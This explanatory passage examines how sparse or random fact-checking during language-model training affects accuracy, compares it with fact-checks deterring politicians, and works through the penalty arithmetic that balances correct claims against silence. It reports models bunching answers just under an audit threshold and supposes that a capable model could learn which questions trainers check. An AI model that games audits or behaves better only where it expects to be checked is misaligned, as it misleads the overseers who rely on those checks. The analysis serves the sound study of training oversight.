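Subtler audit rules may have a similar effect. In one condition of *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, the researchers audited an answer only when two reward models' scores differed by more than a fixed amount. Afterwards, 3.7 percent more answers than expected fell just below that threshold, compared with 0.1 percent more under random audits, though the difference could be due to chance. Otherwise, each targeted audit was about as useful as a random one.

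A sentence from which the checker extracts no claim receives no penalty, whether the trainer checks a random 5 percent of answers or all of them. A trainer can narrow this loophole only by changing the reward, for instance by adding a checklist or a penalty for hedging.

### Penalties without fear

A fact-check deters a politician only if the politician expects it. If Nyhan and Reifler's letters worked, they did so by making legislators think about exposure. The training in Wang's experiment didn't depend on the model expecting a particular sum to be checked, because the procedure made high-scoring kinds of answer more common either way. Average penalties therefore affect even a model that has no concept of being caught, provided it produces enough answers for the average to emerge from the noise.

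The trainer also chooses the penalty, which voters and rivals set for a politician. A trainer who checks one claim in twenty can multiply the penalty by 20, and can decide what truth and silence are worth as well. Suppose a true claim earns 1 point, a false one loses L, and silence earns nothing. A model that is right with probability q gains by speaking only if

q > L / (1 + L)

With a penalty of L = 1, the model should make a claim only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with L = 9 only when it is more than 90 percent sure. Harsher penalties therefore make the model's claims more accurate but fewer. If the checker mistakenly rejects an obscure true claim half the time, any L above 1 also teaches the model to leave that claim out, however sure the model is.

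Training also differs from deterrence because its effects can last after checking stops. A trained model's habits are stored in its parameters, whereas Nyhan and Reifler found no significant effect on negative ratings after the election. Chen and colleagues' model improved on new questions that earned it no reward. However, they measured the improvement with the original version of the same claim-checking program, so they did not show that the model became more careful about claims such a program cannot judge.

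The prediction that sparse checks would make long factual answers accurate is also an inference. It combines Chen and colleagues' results, where a program scored every answer, with Wang's, where a program could check each sum perfectly. Checking would be noisier if answers contained dozens of claims and the checker made errors, and training might then need many more checks.

Most of these models had between half a billion and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest systems. A more capable model might learn from subtle cues which questions trainers tend to check. Training could then make it more accurate on those questions than on others, even if the trainers meant the checks to be random.
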